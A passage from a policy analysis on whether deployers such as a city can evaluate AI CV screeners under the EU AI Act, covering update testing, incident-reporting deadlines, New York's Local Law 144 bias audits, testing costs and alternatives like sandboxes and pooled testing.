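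The comparison has to include each group. Suppose a new version misses 15 of the 300 qualified applicants, compared with 18 before. The vendor could truthfully call this an improvement, even if the misses among people with foreign degrees had risen from 6 to 11 of 60. That result would be "shown unacceptable". For this reason, Chishti and colleagues recommend testing each kind of risk separately and blocking an update until it passes every test. Their trial was small, with 25 prompts run by hand on seven Claude models, and they admit choosing the pass marks by intuition.

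A city can't block an update that the vendor releases to all its customers at once, so the contract should provide a period in which both versions are available. If it doesn't, the city can stop using the scores until it has tested the new version.

*AI Assurance* identifies simultaneous changes to the model and the prompt as the riskiest kind. If the results get worse, nobody can tell which change caused it. The city should ask the vendor to test the new model with the old prompt first, and then with the new one.

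Abraham and Bucknall propose similar rules for model companies. A company would have to run a full new evaluation after a large change in capabilities, update its documentation after measurable drift, and publish a notice after changing a component such as the system prompt. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative. The vendor would know from these notices when to retest, but the city would still have to decide whether the new results were good enough for its own posts.

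### What to report to the vendor and the authorities

Under Article 26, the city must tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority if normal use may present a risk, and must report serious incidents immediately. Where relevant, it must also send the vendor ordinary monitoring results, such as errors and drift, which the vendor needs for its own monitoring under Article 72. For example, the vendor might not learn that its product misreads Romanian diplomas unless a city reports it.

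For serious incidents, the European Commission's draft guidance defines "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, the vendor's reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to Freshfields. The Commission took comments on the draft until November 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

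Those duties include the deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The vendor must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the vendor or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A screener that discriminated against applicants in several countries could fall under the two-day limit, but a single city might not know that other employers had the same problem.

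Suppose a recruiter confirms on a Monday that the screener marked down an applicant for being "close to retirement". The city should suspend use, save the logs and version details, and inform the vendor and the authority the same day. If the vendor hasn't replied by Tuesday evening, the city should prepare to file the full report itself. The city doesn't need to know the cause yet, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report.

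During its investigation, the vendor must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, even if the change would fix the fault. Before accepting a corrected version, the city should ask for written confirmation that the vendor has informed them. It should then test that version like any other update.

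## Whether deployers can be relied on to evaluate

An evaluation like the city's takes some statistics, many hours of recruiters' time and a willingness to drop a product that the city has already paid for. Many deployers lack at least one of these. The case for relying on deployers anyway has four premises:

1. A system performs differently in different places.
2. The deployer is best placed to observe how it performs locally.
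3. The deployer can test it competently.
4. The deployer will act on a bad result.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true, because a city that tests badly or ignores the results does not protect anyone. Hospitals' experience with Epic's sepsis models is good evidence that performance differs between sites. The evidence for the other three claims is more mixed.

### What a deployer is well placed to see

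Only the city has its applicants' CVs, knows what it wants from a care assistant and can watch how far down the list its recruiters read. A vendor could not learn these things even from careful tests of its own.

Rare faults are harder for a deployer to detect. Suppose the screener wrongly rejects 11% of qualified people with an unusual diploma, compared with 6% of everyone else, and each of 50 cities gets four such applicants a year. No city will notice the difference from its own four cases. The vendor might notice it across all 200, but only if the cities send it their recruiters' judgements. The deployer is therefore best placed to judge how well a product suits its own posts, but is unlikely to detect faults spread thinly across many customers.

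### What testing costs and who has the skill

The European Commission's cost estimates hardly cover deployers. They come from a study that the think tank CEPS did with two consultancies for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The study put compliance at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% applies in full only to companies that do none of the required work already. The researchers also estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, but only providers need one. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said the impact assessment left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management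 system.

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that deployers, then called "users", would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. Providers would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The deployers' figure doesn't include testing, which the law never expressly requires of them.

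Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a newer estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission but names no document. Mills applies the estimate to systems already covered by product-safety rules, so even if it is correct, it wouldn't describe a CV screener.

The city can make a rough estimate of the cost itself. Labelling 1,200 applications takes 120 hours, which costs €4,800 at €40 an hour. If planning, submitting the applications and analysing the results take another 120 hours, one evaluation for care posts costs about €10,000. Outside specialists charge much more per hour. The certification company BSI (2025) lists a price of €2,390 a day for assessing an AI provider's quality management system, so five days at that rate would cost about €12,000.

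Small employers have too few applicants to test a hiring product properly, however much they spend. A test with a good chance of passing a sound product needs about 390 qualified applicants. A small town that gets 100 applicants a year, a quarter of them qualified, would need more than 15 years to collect that many. But a recruiter could read all 100 applications in five hours, at three minutes each, so the town has little reason to buy the product.

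Large public bodies may not be organised well enough to evaluate their AI tools, since staff can't test tools they don't know their colleagues are using. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up audit in which the state's Comptroller found that New York City still has no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use. Agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June 2026, and the city has budgeted six posts for it.

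Some deployers don't think testing is their job. Sharma found that organisations read the Act's long list of provider obligations and assumed the vendor's documents would cover their own use of the system.

A city with thousands of applicants and a few analysts could therefore plausibly evaluate a system competently, but most small firms and towns are unlikely to manage it alone.

### What happened when New York made employers responsible

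Whether deployers act on bad results depends a good deal on what they stand to lose. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a disappointing pilot. British police chiefs raised their face-search threshold because of bias but soon reversed the change. New York City offers evidence about private employers, because it allowed them to use hiring tools only if the tools had been tested.

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year, the results are public and candidates know about the tool. A vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out.

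The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors count the people who score above the median instead. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that scored people at random would be useless for hiring but would still get ratios close to 1.

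#### The first count

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined compliance in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

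The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, considers itself exempt or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

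The published results were very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers had a motive to do so, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law. An employer that doesn't publish its audit risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more.

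#### What the audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collects all 116 audits that the team could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers published unflattering figures. This is compatible with the earlier count because one audit contains many ratios.

The audits were often poor evidence about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could rely on an audit that included little or none of the employer's own data. Some auditors used invented test data instead, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. The rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability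 and Back* (2024).

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are unknown and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, and their ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. On this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones. A city that tests for bias needs to count the applicants it can't classify,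 or its results will have the same weakness.

#### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 "ineffective". Auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

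Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could find an employer that had published nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked where such evidence would be. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It cited limited resources and declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement.

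The department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but most of the recent department initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. Employers may face more inspections, but there is little sign yet that they test their tools better.

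From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to tell applicants about automated hiring tools but won't need bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). In a discrimination case, however, courts may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. This gives employers there a reason to test, whereas in New York a published test mostly creates legal risk.

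### How far the New York lesson applies in the EU

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act cites New York City's bill as an example of a separate law for one use of AI, an option the Commission considered alongside a general law.

The loophole that did the most damage in New York is narrower in the EU. A New York employer can escape the law by giving the tool's score less weight than an interview. A deployer can't do this under the AI Act, because the exception for minor tasks never covers profiling. A vendor could still misclassify its own product, but vendors that rely on the exception have to register, so the authorities can start by checking those.

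The pressure to hide results is also weaker, because a deployer sends its fundamental rights impact assessment to an authority and doesn't have to publish test figures on its careers page. Some pressure remains because a written record of a disparity could help a rejected applicant in a European court as well. But European equality law also gives employers a reason to test and keep the results, because an employer that has to disprove discrimination will want evidence. The strength of that incentive depends on how many applicants sue, and many may not sue because few know why software ranked them as it did.

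Two parts of the lesson do apply to Europe. First, an audit on pooled data can satisfy a law without showing how a tool treats one employer's applicants, and a European deployer could likewise complete a rights-assessment form without examining how its system affects people. Second, enforcement needs people who look for violations. It was hard to establish whether employers obeyed an express duty with a prescribed calculation, so authorities will find it even harder to check a duty that the Act only implies.

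New York's experience is weaker evidence about whether employers are able to test, because the law required them to hire an auditor and prescribed the calculation. Few employers therefore had reason to try a better method.

### Who should bear the burden

There is a good argument for leaving testing to vendors. The vendor earns money from the product, employs the engineers and can correct faults. If 500 employers each spend €10,000 testing the same hiring screener, they spend €5 million in total, and many of them will find the same problem with foreign diplomas that the vendor could have found once for everyone. A vendor that expects its customers to test may also test less itself and blame them when something goes wrong. Deployers also have a reason not to test, because they would have to suspend the product if they found a serious risk.

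Some rejected job applicants in the United States have sued Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, claiming that its AI tools discriminate against older, minority and disabled people (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, 2026). If such claims succeed, vendors will have a stronger financial reason to test their tools, whether or not their customers do.

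Defenders of deployer testing reply that the vendor's tests should establish whether the product works across its intended purpose. Even perfect vendor tests couldn't establish whether the city should use it for care posts, with the city's own job descriptions and cut-off, when recruiters read only the first 100 applications.

The reply is right, but it justifies less testing than a deployer with poor documentation ends up doing. A screener that can't read common foreign diplomas is a defective product, and the vendor should find and fix the defect before anyone buys it. If four-fifths of each employer's €10,000 goes on questions like this, good vendor testing would cut the total from €5 million to €1 million plus the cost of the vendor's own tests. Only deployers can do the testing that the remaining fifth pays for. When the city has to test more than that because its vendor didn't, it should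 try to recover the extra cost through the price or the contract.

The reply also doesn't address the incentive for deployers not to look for problems. The city's decision rule removes that incentive within the city, because missing evidence rules out unrestricted use. New York tried something similar by law, but it worked badly because employers could decide that the rule didn't apply to them and hardly anyone checked. A legal duty on deployers would need a scope they can't choose, active inspection, and some credit for honest testing, as in Connecticut. Without these, it is reasonable to rely on large, well-run deployers to answer local questions, but not on deployers in general, and not on any deployer to find faults in the product.

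### Other ways to get the evidence

Several other arrangements could supply some of the evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Arrangement | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure by the provider | Results and weaknesses that the provider already knows | Anything that nobody has measured |
| A provider's test kit, run on local data | Error rates for the deployer's own cases | Errors that the kit doesn't count, and how staff use the output |
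| Shared testing by a sector | Faults common to many users, and results for small groups | The effect of one deployer's criteria and settings |
| An independent evaluator | Problems that the vendor or deployer would prefer to overlook | Anything outside the access and budget it gets |
| A regulatory sandbox | Design and legal problems before release | Performance at later customers, or after later changes |

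Disclosure requires the least from the deployer. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies that the city of San José launched in 2023, publishes a standard AI FactSheet for vendors to complete. A small town can ask for the completed form without writing its own questions. But the vendor still chooses the answers, so the form can turn into advertising. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines this problem for AI that public bodies buy.

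A test kit reduces the skill that a deployer needs. In 2024, Epic released free software called seismometer, which hospitals can use to evaluate AI models on their own patients' data. A recruitment vendor could supply a similar program that submits the city's applications, compares the scores with recruiters' labels and calculates the intervals. The city would still have to label the applications, which takes half the time in the estimate above. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their company makes to automate New York's bias tests. They still list data requirements and data reliability among the main difficulties. The city should also check how a kit defines an error, because a vendor could choose a definition that suits its product.

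Shared testing helps most with small groups. The National Physical Laboratory's test of face-search software served all the British police forces that use the national database, so no force had to recruit its own volunteers. Ten towns that use the same CV screener could likewise pool their labelled applications, or just the counts if data protection law prevents them from sharing CVs.

Pooling can also hide a local failure. Suppose each of the ten towns has 40 qualified applicants with foreign degrees. The screener misses two of the 40 in nine towns and ten in the last, perhaps because that town uses a higher cut-off. The pooled miss rate is 28 of 400, or 7%, with an upper confidence limit of 9.9%, so the group stays within a 10% limit. The last town's miss rate is 25%, and its 40 cases are enough to show that the rate is above 10%, but only if somebody calculates each town's results separately.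 New York's pooled audits usually gave readers no way to do this.

Independent evaluators bring skill and some distance from the product. Outsiders found two problems that the interview-scoring vendor's risk management had not fully covered. New York's law also created a market for auditors, 11 of whom produced the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. An auditor that depends on its client for fees and data has reasons to be lenient. The city can reduce this problem by setting the criteria itself, paying the same fee whatever the result, and agreeing beforehand that it will keep the full report.

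Regulatory sandboxes let a company develop and test an AI system under an authority's supervision before release. The AI Act requires member states to provide them. Spain started a pilot early, admitted twelve high-risk systems in 2025 and used that work in its agency's practical guides. Sandboxes are mainly for providers, but Article 58 lets a provider apply together with a deployer, so the vendor and the city could enter the CV screener and use care posts as the test case. The authority might then notice a missing language or a weak oversight procedure while the vendor can still easily change the design. With only a dozen places in a country the size of Spain, most products will never go through a sandbox, and one that does may run on a different model by the time another city buys it.
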